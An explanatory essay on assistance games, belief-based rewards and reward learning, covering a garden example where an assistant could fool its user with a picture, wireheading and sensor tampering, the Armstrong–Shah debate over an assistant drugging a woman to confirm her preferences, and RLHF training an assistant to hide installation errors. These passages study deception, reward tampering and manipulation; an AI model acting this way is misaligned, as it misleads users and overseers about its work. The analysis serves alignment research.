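The garden has a stable but poor policy, while some games have no stable fixed plan at all. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes a game in which the first player can settle for a moderate payoff for both players or let the second player choose. If she chooses, she can take 9 and leave him 1, or give him 9 and keep 1. She strongly wants to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. If he expects her to take the 9, then letting her choose was generous,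 and she wants to give. If he expects her to give, then letting her choose was greedy, and she wants to take. She always prefers the opposite of what he predicts, so no fixed plan is stable. An assistant would face a similar problem with a user who enjoys surprises. *Language-based Games* (2013) gives a romantic example, in which Bob's payoff from proposing falls as Alice becomes more confident that he will propose.

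What players will learn after the last move can also change how they play. The 2020 survey gives the example of a fashion model. Each person has a favourite brightness of clothing between 0 and 2. He wants to wear it, but he also wants others to think his favourite is close to 1, the fashionable value. If others can judge only by his clothes, and take anything other than 1 as a sign of extreme taste, everyone wears brightness 1. If everyone's true taste will be revealed afterwards anyway, each person wears his favourite. Traditional game theory doesn't need to specify what players learn after the game, because that information cannot affect their payoffs.

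In an ordinary assistance game, nothing Ana observes after the last action can change the reward. With a belief-based reward, a later observation can, and this can lead the assistant to replant the garden. Suppose that after the assistant finishes, Ana walks outside with probability q and sees whether the plants are real. If b is her probability that they are real after seeing a green view, replanting is worth 10q + (1 − q) × 10b − 3, and the picture is worth (1 − q) × 10b − 1. The difference is 10q − 2, whatever b is. If she goes outside more than one time in five, the assistant replants regardless of what she expects, so she can trust the view when she stays in.

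### Why a larger state does not solve it

Adding Ana's last observation to the state was enough to express a preference about the view, but it is not enough to express one about her confidence. Suppose the garden is dead, the picture is in the window and the view is green. The reward is 9 if she expects replanting and 4 if she expects pictures. The state, the actions and θ are the same in both cases, so R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) can return only one number. Recording all her observations does not help either, because the two histories are identical on the first day.

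A modeller might add the belief itself to the state. The reward is then a function of the state, but the transition distribution T must give the probability of each possible next belief. After Ana sees a green view, her probability that the garden is alive should be 1 if the assistant replants and 0.5 if it hangs pictures. T depends only on the current state and the two actions, and the modeller specifies it before anyone solves the game, so it cannot depend on the assistant's policy. The robot in the cellar ran into a related limit, since its owner cared about what the door would have allowed. Ana cares about what the assistant would have done with a dead garden, even in winters when the garden survives.

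A reward over states can represent any belief-based preference if the states include enough about the players' beliefs. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) proves that for every psychological game there is a game with the same preferences in which utility depends on the state, as long as the states encode what each player believes, what she believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. But this construction relies on the definition of equilibrium to make those beliefs match the strategies. In an assistance game the modeller would need to add the same requirement, and the optimal policy pair would no longer be guaranteed to meet it.

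Adding the human's beliefs to the state works when those beliefs change by a fixed rule. Observer-aware decision processes do this in planning research, where an agent chooses its actions partly for what an observer will infer from them. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends these processes to an observer who sees only part of what happens. The observer makes her own assumption about the agent's goal, solves the agent's problem under that assumption, treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational, and updates her beliefs about the state from what she sees. The agent sees everything, including what she has seen, so it can calculate her belief at every step. The pair (state, her belief) can then serve as the state of an ordinary decision process, and the agent's reward can depend on her belief in any way the designer chooses. In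 one of the paper's grid examples, a robot takes a longer route to its goal because the observer can see more of it.

This works because the observer's assumption about the agent is an input to the model, and she keeps it whatever the agent does. If Ana assumes, for example, that her assistant replants dead gardens, the calculation has a definite answer, which is to hang the picture and collect 9. This is an excellent result under the model, even though Ana is wrong about her garden after every hard frost.

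Real people are somewhere in between. Ana would probably start with some trust, find a picture one day, and be warier afterwards. If her way of learning from experience is fixed, the modeller can still put her record of experiences into the state. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a general version in which a person attaches rewards to a state in her own mind, which she updates with each action and observation, and which may differ from the state that the designer uses. A system that learns from her choices then has to infer both her states and the rewards she attaches to them. No such record can cover an Ana who knows her assistant's policy and reasons from it, which is the kind of Ana that an optimal policy pair assumes.

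### Wanting to know and not wanting to know

When a single decision maker's reward depends on its own beliefs, the problem of fooling somebody disappears, because the decision maker knows what it has done. Araya-López and colleagues (2010) replaced the state-based reward in a POMDP with one that depends on the decision maker's belief, a model now called a ρ-POMDP. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) gives the usual motive, that a reward over states deals with uncertainty only indirectly, which is awkward when the task is to find something out.

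A belief-based reward is sometimes equivalent to a state-based one. As *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains, a ρ-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP whenever the reward is linear in the belief, meaning that it is the sum over states of each state's probability times a fixed reward for that state. Ana's reward of 10 × probability is linear because it is the probability-weighted average of 10 for a living garden and 0 for a dead one. If she did her own gardening, she would act as a state-based Ana does, since she would know which gardens she had replanted. The averages of 8.5, 4.5 and 5 under known policies are also the same as for a state-based Ana, because her reward is linear and someone who draws correct conclusions from a known policy is, on average, as confident as she should be.

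A reward that is not linear in her belief has no state-based equivalent. Suppose Ana mainly wants to be sure whether the garden is alive, and her reward is 10 × |2b − 1|, where b is her probability that it is. The 2026 paper uses a measure of this form, the distance between the belief and complete uncertainty. She gets 10 if she is sure that the garden is alive, 10 if she is sure that it is dead, and 0 if she has no idea. A linear reward with 10 at both ends would also be 10 in the middle. Or suppose she dreads bad news, and her reward is 10 × √b. At b = 0.5 her reward is about 7.1, but finding out would give her an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5.

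| Ana's reward | Known to replant | Known to hang pictures | Known to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 10b | **8.5** | 4.5 | 5 |
| Wants to know: 10 × \|2b − 1\| | 8.5 | −0.5 | **10** |
| Dreads bad news: 10√b | **8.5** | 6.6 | 5 |

These are averages over winters in which the garden survives and winters in which it does not, minus the costs. The Ana who wants to know is best served by an assistant that leaves her window alone. This policy is also stable, because if she expects it, a picture would bring her only 9 when the garden is dead, against 10 for the truth. The Ana who dreads bad news is best served by replanting. If the soil were too ruined for anything to grow, she would knowingly choose the picture, and an assistant that showed her the dead garden would be giving her information she had good reason to refuse.

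Economists have studied such preferences, especially in medicine. *Emotional Agency* (Koszegi, 2006) presents a model close to an assistance game, in which an informed party, such as a doctor, aims only to maximise the utility of an uninformed one, such as her patient. The patient's utility depends on his feelings about his future as well as on what happens to him. If the doctor cannot simply reveal what she knows, she tends to recommend the treatment associated with good news. She might recommend fighting an advanced cancer to give him hope, even when his physical health does not justify it.

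Koszegi's conclusion about this doctor matches the garden table's result for the assistant. Since the patient's hope comes from his beliefs about actual outcomes, undistorted recommendations would leave him both better off and more hopeful on average. The doctor harms him in the long run by trying to be kind in each case. If she can prove what she knows, she passes on good news and pretends to know nothing when the news is bad, unless his ignorance would lead him into a very serious mistake. A patient who understood this would take her silence as a bad sign.

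That result is theoretical and does not measure how many patients would rather not know. The experiments that Battigalli and Dufwenberg cited in 2009 in support of belief-based models mostly study guilt in trust games, where one person decides whether to hand money to another who may keep it all. They test whether people mind disappointing someone's expectations, and they show that beliefs can matter in themselves. They don't establish whether people would accept a false belief because it is pleasant. A preference such as 10√b doesn't establish this either, since Ana chooses uncertainty under that preference and is never deceived.

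### Perceptions as evidence

Ana's behaviour does not show that she values the view itself. She goes to the window every morning, is pleased when the view is green, and would pick the greener of two photographs of her garden. She would do all of this even if she cared only about the state of the garden, because a green view is her evidence that the garden is alive. An assistant that learns from these choices needs to separate what she wants for its own sake from what she wants because of its connection with something else.

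Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related mistake, which is to confuse the reward of a state with its value. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In their terms, the reward r of a state is what she gets from being in it, and its value V also counts the rewards she can expect afterwards. A learned reward function conflates the two if, up to a change of scale and an added constant, it equals (1 − β)r + βV for some β above 0.

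Their three-state example shows that even a small β can do great damage. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has a one in a hundred chance of success. Once it leaves, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100, and returns to the start. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent get that far. Under the learned reward, a round earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

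The standard way of learning rewards from people's comparisons, which systems trained with human feedback also use, can produce this error even when people answer carefully. The method assumes that a person comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the rewards within each clip, but people also consider where each clip leaves things. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals V plus a constant if people choose in this forward-looking way, each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and enough comparisons link all the states together. This is complete conflation, with β equal to 1. Longer clips yield a mixture of the reward and V.

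Their real-world evidence is weaker than their theorems. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that other researchers had trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. Their other main illustration is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting its patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never moves on to the longer periods that would cure him. The result about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings.

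Ana's case also differs from Alice's because vegetables cause health, while a green view is only a sign of the garden. An assistant that serves Alice too many vegetables at least does her some good, but a green view does nothing for the garden. The theorems do not cover signs, but the error has the same source. A green view raises Ana's estimate of what she has, and she chooses accordingly. A learner that takes her choices as a direct report of reward then attaches the 10 to the view, and becomes the assistant that loses 8 by hanging a picture for a state-based Ana.

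To separate means from ends, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 changing the assumed model of choice to include the value of the state where each clip ends, and learning the reward r and the value function V together. To separate signs from what they stand for, the comparisons have to include cases where the view doesn't match the condition of the garden. For example, Ana could be offered a living garden behind a blank wall or a dead one behind a beautiful picture, at the same price. If her reward depends on the state of the world, she takes the wall, and if it depends on her perceptions, she takes the picture. This comparison works only because Ana knows what is behind the picture, which she couldn't learn from two photographs of the view from her window.

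## Does a reward over states prevent wireheading?

The picture in Ana's window is meant to mislead Ana, but an assistant could also tape a picture of a living garden over the lens of its own camera. If its payoff were a score computed from the camera image, this would be the easiest way to get a perfect score, whatever happened to the plants. Researchers call this wireheading, which means getting the signal of success without succeeding. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains until they forgot to eat and sleep (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

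In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the plants and not on the image. Under some demanding assumptions about what the assistant knows, it therefore has nothing to gain from the tape.

### Why forged evidence should earn nothing

In 2011 Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box", a device with which an agent controls everything its sensors receive. An agent that maximises a reward signal has an incentive to build one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report 1.

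Two proposals from the same period changed what the agent maximises. Hibbard, in 2012, had it compute its payoff from its model of the environment instead of from its observations. If such an agent tapes over its camera, its model includes the tape and the dead garden behind it, so it scores the dead garden. Dewey, in 2011, proposed that the agent could start without knowing its utility function, learn about it from observation, and improve the world by that standard. An assistance game has both features.

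The value of an assistant's policy π, with the human's policy held fixed, is

V(π) = Σ_θ P₀(θ) × E[ R(s₀, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ R(s₁, a_H, a_R; θ) + … | π, θ ]

where the actions in each term are those taken at that step. The assistant's later beliefs about θ do not appear in the formula. They matter only because they influence which actions it takes. The argument that such an assistant will not wirehead needs three premises:

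1. The reward depends on the state, the actions and θ, and not on what the assistant observes or believes.
2. Nothing that the assistant does can change θ.
3. The assistant knows how its observations come about, including what they look like after it has interfered with them.

Under these premises, forging a signal does not itself change the reward, but it discards information. In the office-supplies game, an assistant that sees what the human makes averages about 66.7 from its own batch (the mean of 75, 50 and 75). Suppose it can doctor its camera to show two paperclips whatever she made. Since it knows the image is forged, it learns nothing, makes the mixed batch and earns 50, about 16.7 less.

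An assistant that graded itself after looking at the image would reach the opposite conclusion. Seeing two paperclips in the doctored image, it would estimate the average of θ as 5/6, make 90 paperclips and credit itself with 75, which is more than the 66.7 expected without the forgery. The true average value of those paperclips is 45. Both assistants have the same reward function and prior, but this one averages over its beliefs about θ after the forgery instead of its beliefs beforehand, as the formula requires.

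Everitt and colleagues reach the same result with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. In a system like CIRL, the human's data reach the reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles flips the reward settings. An ordinary reward maximiser flips the settings until both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, and collects everything. An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence, and knows that the correction is trustworthy, goes straight to the user and then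 collects diamonds.

Their proof assumes that the human's data do not affect the state, do not reveal how the world works, and are not an input to the reward. CIRL satisfies this only roughly, because its data are the human's actions, which change the state and are an input to R. For example, an assistant may want the human to slice the bread because sliced bread is useful, apart from what the slicing reveals.

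Wanting better evidence can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn her preferences. In the office-supplies game, an assistant that knew θ exactly would average a reward of about 67.8, only 1.1 more than it gets by watching the user. If the reward counts paperclips and staples but not her distress, the assistant will interrogate her for an expected gain of about one paperclip.

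Hibbard's idea computes the reward from the agent's internal model, so retraining that model can cause a problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that 90% confidence in one of two states might be represented as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A reward function written for the old format would then favour the wrong state. An agent that foresees this may have an incentive to stop people from updating its model, although Everitt and colleagues also describe designs without that incentive.

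### When evidence turns into payment

Everitt and Hutter show that the most obvious way to build a value learner produces an assistant that judges its own results by the beliefs it ends up with. Their example is a chess program that assigns probability 2/3 to u₁, the true hypothesis, under which a lost game is worth −1, and probability 1/3 to u₂, under which a lost game is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. After observing a reward signal, the program updates these probabilities and uses them to value the outcome.

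The program decides to lose the game and rig its sensor to report 1. Only u₂ assigns 1 to a lost game, so the report makes the program certain that u₂ is correct, and under u₂ the lost game is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that this program values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, even though it treats the signal as evidence.

The program goes wrong because it uses two probability distributions that disagree. It predicts the sensor's report with one that accounts for the rigging, under which a report of 1 is certain. It interprets the report with another, under which a report of 1 after a loss has a probability of only 1/3 and therefore counts as strong evidence. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action after which the two distributions would disagree about what the program will see. Under this constraint a lost game is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,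 and the program prefers the neutral position.

A toy simulation tested the constraint with 20 states and four kinds of sensor, including one that always reported the maximum reward of 3. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose that sensor. The constrained agent inferred the right distribution over utility functions and, under most settings, had only honest sensors to choose from. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. In the chess example, a sensor stuck at 0 also satisfies the constraint, so the agent might still choose it by accident, though it has no incentive to.

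An optimal policy pair in an assistance game needs no such constraint, because the assistant uses the same distribution, built from P₀, T and the human's policy, to predict her actions and to infer her preferences from them. An engineer who approximates the game with a learned predictor of behaviour and a separately written rule for inferring preferences loses this guarantee.

### A room where her wishes look different

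An assistant with no reason to falsify evidence can still have false evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) constructs a small CIRL game in which the assistant ends up in the wrong place without tampering with anything.

There are two states, s₁ and s₂. The assistant can move the pair to either one, or it can play w, which leaves the outcome to the human. She prefers s₁. In s₂, a sensory fault makes the assistant misread her, so that when she tries to get to s₁ it sees her trying to stay. Her attempts succeed half the time. Two hypotheses fit what the assistant sees:

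| | H1 (true) | H2 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| State she prefers | s₁ | s₂ |
| What she does in s₂ | tries to leave | tries to stay |
| Assistant's view of her in s₂ | faulty | sound |
| What the assistant sees her do | try to stay | try to stay |
| How often they then move to s₁ | half the time | half the time |

The last two rows are identical, so the assistant cannot distinguish the hypotheses by watching her in s₂. Watching her in s₁ doesn't help either, because her actions there have no effect on where the pair goes next. Suppose her preferred state is worth 1 per step and the other 0, and the assistant initially thinks a sound view is nine times as likely as a faulty one. These odds never change, however long it watches. It therefore estimates that s₂ is worth 0.9 per step and s₁ is worth 0.1, so it moves to s₂ and stays there. With a faulty view, she gets 0 per step in s₂ instead of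 the 1 she would get in s₁.

All three premises can hold here. The assistant allows that its view may be faulty. The argument showed only that such an assistant has no reason to create false evidence, and this one did not create any.

The harm depends on the assistant having a move that the human lacks, since she cannot force the pair to stay in s₂, but assistants are useful largely because they can do things that people can't. If the pair sometimes drifted into s₂ by chance, the assistant would need only the power to keep them there, not the power to go there at will. A fault that exactly reverses her intentions may also seem contrived, and Everitt and colleagues concede that their construction is much more involved than the one that defeats an ordinary reward maximiser, so CIRL assistants may be less vulnerable.

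The example is also a worst case. If sound views are nine times as common as faulty ones, the assistant is right nine times in ten, and no other policy does better on average. This defence works only if those odds are correct, and the assistant cannot check them from inside the game.

The 2017 paper proves a more general result about agents that treat an observed reward purely as evidence of the true one. If such an agent cannot learn which states give a false reward, its average loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n in the worst case, where n is the number of states that might give one. With 100 such states, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1. The worst case is the same for an agent that simply maximizes the observed reward.

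Learning becomes possible if the agent can get information about a state without being in it. Everitt and colleagues show that it can recover the true reward if, for every state, it gets information either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could give false information. If at most one state could be wrong, three are enough, because at least two are right and the agent can go with the majority. CIRL does poorly here because a person's action in one state tells the assistant mainly about states that she could soon reach. People's stories, or careful evaluations in the laboratory, can provide information about any state from anywhere. In the two-state game, the assistant would only need to ask her in s₁ which state she prefers.

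### The drug

Wireheading does not require a sensory fault if the human behaves misleadingly in some state, and an assistant might be able to put her in that state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite a hypothesis that Stuart Russell raised in 2019, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart Armstrong argued that a CIRL assistant would have similar motives. If it could predict and manipulate the human's behaviour, it could force her to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. In his usual example, the assistant injects a woman with heroin, she asks for more, and the assistant concludes that she wanted it.

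Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.01 to her wanting the drug. After a dose, she can press a button to ask for more. The assistant assumes that she presses it with probability 0.99 if she wants the drug and 0.01 if she doesn't. Each press therefore multiplies the assistant's odds that she wants the drug by 99.

| Presses so far | Assistant that takes presses at face value | Assistant that knows drugged people press regardless |
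|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

In the right-hand column a press is equally likely whether or not she wants the drug, so it carries no information.

Before the first dose, the face-value assistant doesn't expect her to press, though two presses would make it nearly certain that wireheading her was giving her what she wanted. By its own model, she presses with probability 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. If a dose is worth 5 to someone who wants it and −5 to someone who doesn't, the assistant expects the first dose to be worth −4.9. It also can't expect the first dose to change its probability that she wants it, on average. A press would raise that probability from 0.01 to 0.50 and no press would lower it to about 0.0001, but the average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.01. This property, called conservation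 of expected evidence, holds for every agent that updates by Bayes' rule on a single model.

If she is exposed to the drug by accident, for example when a hospital gives her an opiate after an operation, and then presses twice, the assistant assigns a 99% probability to her wanting the drug. It expects each further dose to be worth 4.9 and supplies it, but each dose is actually worth −5 to her. Every further press raises that probability, so watching her will never correct the mistake.

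The assistant might also give her the drug to learn whether she likes it. One dose loses 4.9 in expectation, but with a probability of about 1% it leads to two presses and then to a series of doses that the assistant expects to be worth 4.9 each. By its own estimate, the experiment is worthwhile if more than about 100 doses would follow the two presses. If it can ask her beforehand and her answer is as reliable as a press, it learns nothing extra from a dose and has no reason to experiment. A face-value assistant that cannot ask and plans for years ahead would give her the drug.

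### The dispute between Armstrong and Shah

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor made the point about expectations in a comment under Armstrong's post. She assumed a 40% chance that the human likes heroin and an 80% chance that she reports her taste correctly, drugged or not. The assistant then expects only a 44% chance that the drugged human will say she likes it, and it learns just as much by leaving her sober. Taylor granted that if the assistant had already drugged her, it would believe what she said.

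Armstrong replied that a capable assistant would learn how drugged people behave and predict the presses with near certainty. The outcome then depends on whether this prediction also changes how the assistant interprets the presses. Taylor reconstructed his assistant as having an accurate model for predicting the human's actions and a separate, naive model for inferring her preferences from them. Such an assistant predicts that she will press twice and that its naive model will then put the probability at 0.99. It therefore scores the first dose at 4.9 instead of −4.9 and drugs her deliberately. The human plays the same role here as the rigged sensor in the chess example.

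Taylor objected that nobody had proposed such a design. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaves this way. He thought this could happen only if the designers wrote the update rule directly, without modelling how preferences cause behaviour, or if they modelled her preferences as caused by the assistant's actions.

Armstrong answered with a formal case, *Heroin model*, that uses one consistent model and treats the human's preferences as an unchangeable historical fact. If the assistant forces heroin on the human, she desperately seeks more, and if it doesn't, she mildly avoids the drug. The assistant assumes that she is perfectly rational. Its hypotheses include simple preferences, such as liking or disliking heroin, and compound ones, such as strongly liking heroin if someone has forced it on her and mildly disliking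 it otherwise. At first it knows little about people and thinks heroin is probably bad for her, so it leaves her alone. Learning how people behave in both situations makes it better at predicting her but also more dangerous, because only the compound preference fits a rational person who behaves that way, and by that preference the best action is to force the drug on her.

Replies under the post found a gap. She never chooses whether the assistant drugs her, so her behaviour says nothing about how the two situations compare. A drug whose only effect is to relieve its own withdrawal symptoms shows why:

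| | Never exposed | Exposed, gets a dose | Exposed, gets none |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the drug | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| It only relieves withdrawal | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In both rows, once she has had a dose, another is worth 10 more to her than none, so she seeks it equally hard. Exposing her to the drug benefits her in the top row and at best does nothing for her in the bottom one. The assistant's belief about which row is correct comes from its prior. Armstrong accepted that preferences need some common scale to be compared, and his model had in effect treated strong craving as strong enjoyment. If she had a chance to lock the medicine cabinet while sober, her choice would show which row is correct.

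Rohin Shah, whose 2020 paper with colleagues broadened the definition of assistance games, took up the argument in comments on a later post by Armstrong, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. A CIRL game has, by construction, one true reward function, so an optimal policy must respect conservation of expected evidence about it, and a policy that rigs the learning process cannot be optimal. Shah said that a system trained to maximise the reward that a fixed update rule infers from the results of its own actions will tend to choose actions that push the rule towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. A system trained to maximise expected reward under the prior, as an assistance game requires, will not. He granted that an assistant with a wrong model of human rationality might try heroin on someone, conclude that they love it and "pump them full of it", but denied that it would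 give them heroin in order to make them ask for more.

Armstrong thought that this difference disappears once the assistant can predict the effect. The assistant then infers that she will ask for more heroin, that asking for it means she likes it, and that giving it to her is therefore an efficient way to satisfy her. It does not classify this as rigging, even if we do.

Shah seems right about assistance games and Armstrong about what happens when someone deploys one. No optimal policy games its own prior, but the prior comes with assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour, and if these are false the woman gets the drug all the same. Four assistants have come up:

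| What it expects after a dose | How it interprets her presses | Would it drug her to satisfy her? | After an accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses are rare | They show what she wants | No | Keeps supplying |
| Presses are nearly certain | A separate rule still takes them at face value | Yes | Keeps supplying |
| Presses are nearly certain | She wants the drug once she has had it | Yes | Keeps supplying |
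| Presses are nearly certain | They show nothing | No | Stops |

Only the assistant in the last row is safe in both columns, and it can't become safe by observing more. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain that neither θ nor the true reward is ever visible, so the assistant can't learn from data inside the model how they relate to her behaviour, and the designer has to specify that link. Armstrong argues that specifying it is almost the whole problem, and that a prior over preferences is of little use without it. He adds that the designer must also define who counts as the human. Otherwise, an assistant could use brain surgery to change the person whose choices it consults.

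Another commenter defended CIRL by arguing that the human is a player too. She would tell the assistant if she knew that another dose would be good for her, and would try to tell it if she knew that the dose would be bad. This helps an assistant that consults her while she is sober, but it helps less if the assistant already predicts everything she would say in every situation and still misinterprets it.

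A different remedy avoids specifying how drugged people behave. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe agents that optimise the reward function the user would have given them if the agents had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the drug case, this is what she would have asked for if nobody had drugged her. Her presses don't change that answer. The agent has to predict it, which it can learn to do if the causes of people's responses are stable. But the agent may also ignore a real change of mind that she would not have had under the harmless policy.

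### The human who asks for bliss

The arguments so far concern an assistant that fools itself and one that alters a human against her θ. But a human's θ could favour the drug if the state includes her brain. An assistant that keeps her in permanent bliss would then be following an optimal policy, and it would fail her by doing anything else.

Everitt and Hutter compare reward maximisers and agents with a utility function over states to people facing Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions but leaves its users useless to the real world. They write that a reward maximiser would enter and a utility agent would not. That is true of a utility agent whose utility depends on what happens outside its head, but an agent whose utility function is defined over states that include its brain, and counts only pleasure, would enter too. The form of the reward determines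 only whose θ the assistant serves and whether forged signals count.

The woman who wants bliss and the woman whom the drug has captured look the same to the assistant, since both press the button. With the payoffs of 5 and −5, the assistant should supply the drug if it is more than 50% sure that she wants it. If the payoff for a mistake were −95, because she would also lose her job and her friends, it should be more than 95% sure. Only choices she makes while sober, knowing what the drug does, can raise its confidence. An assistant that dismisses every request for the drug as a symptom will never supply a captured woman, but it will also keep assigning a probability of 0.01 that a woman wants the drug when she has thought it over for a year and then asked.

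## When the reward is learned from what the human can see

In an assistance game, a person cares about the state of the world, but she may have to judge it by what she sees. If an assistant learns her reward from those judgements, whatever she missed affects what it learns. This matters in practice because developers train most language models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a system's behaviour, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the system to score well on it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the people making the comparisons see only part of what happened.

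### The return as it looks to her

Suppose at first that the human sees everything. Let ξ stand for a whole run of states, and let its return G(ξ) be the discounted sum of a reward on each state. She compares two runs, ξ and ξ′, and is Boltzmann-rational, so she picks ξ with probability

σ(β[G(ξ) − G(ξ′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Each difference in returns gives a different probability that she picks ξ, so the learner can infer the difference from how often she picks it. If β is 1 and she picks ξ 73% of the time, ξ is worth about 1 more than ξ′. Enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

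Now suppose that she sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file. Let O(ξ) be the observation that run ξ produces. She forms a belief B(ξ | o), the probability that run ξ lies behind observation o, and compares expected returns. The expected return of an observation is

(B·G)(o) = Σ_ξ B(ξ | o) × G(ξ),

and she picks the run behind o over the run behind o′ with probability σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]). Ordinary RLHF has the full runs on file and treats her as if she had seen them. It therefore takes the difference between two expected returns for a difference between two actual returns. Up to a constant, the return function it learns is

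G_obs(ξ) = (B·G)(O(ξ)).

Training then produces a policy that maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, rather than J, the average of G. The derivation assumes that each state always produces the same observation. G_obs depends only on what she sees of a run, so it is in effect a perception-based reward, even though her own reward is state-based.

The belief B is fixed here because she judges each run without knowing which policy produced it. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. Her mistakes about particular runs would cancel out, for the same reason that a linear belief-based Ana who knew her assistant's policy was on average as confident as she should have been. People who rate samples from a system still in training do not meet these conditions.

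### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure her mistakes about a run with two numbers. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging each over the runs that a policy produces gives the policy's own errors. Two definitions follow, both relative to a reference policy:

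- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and also a lower J.

Overjustification can do harm, even though it gives the human a less pessimistic picture of what happened. Lang and colleagues give the example of a student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it but the student gets less help.

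Their theorem compares the policy RLHF prefers, which is best by J_obs but not by J, with a truly best policy, which is best by J but not by J_obs. Relative to the truly best policy, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. On every run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻. Moving from the truly best policy to the RLHF policy raises J_obs and lowers J, so it raises the average of E⁺ − E⁻. The average of E⁺ must therefore rise, or the average of E⁻ must fall, or both. A rise in E⁺ is deceptive inflation because J_obs has also risen, and a fall in E⁻ is overjustification because J has also fallen.

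Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some end other than the truth. It does not require an intention to deceive, so a policy that hides its bad luck counts as deceptive. The theorem does not show how much a wrong policy loses.

### The hidden error message

In the main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers, worth 1 to her. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the graphics card. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation succeeds, which has probability p, and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure lowers her reward by a further r, because she dislikes the concealment.

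If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. If she gives probability h to a hidden failure, she values such a log at 1 − h(5 + r).

| After the drivers, the assistant | True average return J | Return as it looks to her, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 15p − 4 | 15p − 4 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | 15p − 4 − (1 − p)r | 15p − 4 + (1 − p)[5 − h(5 + r)] |

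Discarding errors is never better than logging them under her true reward, but it scores higher on J_obs whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, discarding scores higher unless she suspects a hidden failure behind at least five in six silent logs. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, logging errors has a true value of 3.5 and a J_obs of 3.5, while discarding them has a true value of 3 and a J_obs of 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to discard errors, which is deceptive inflation.

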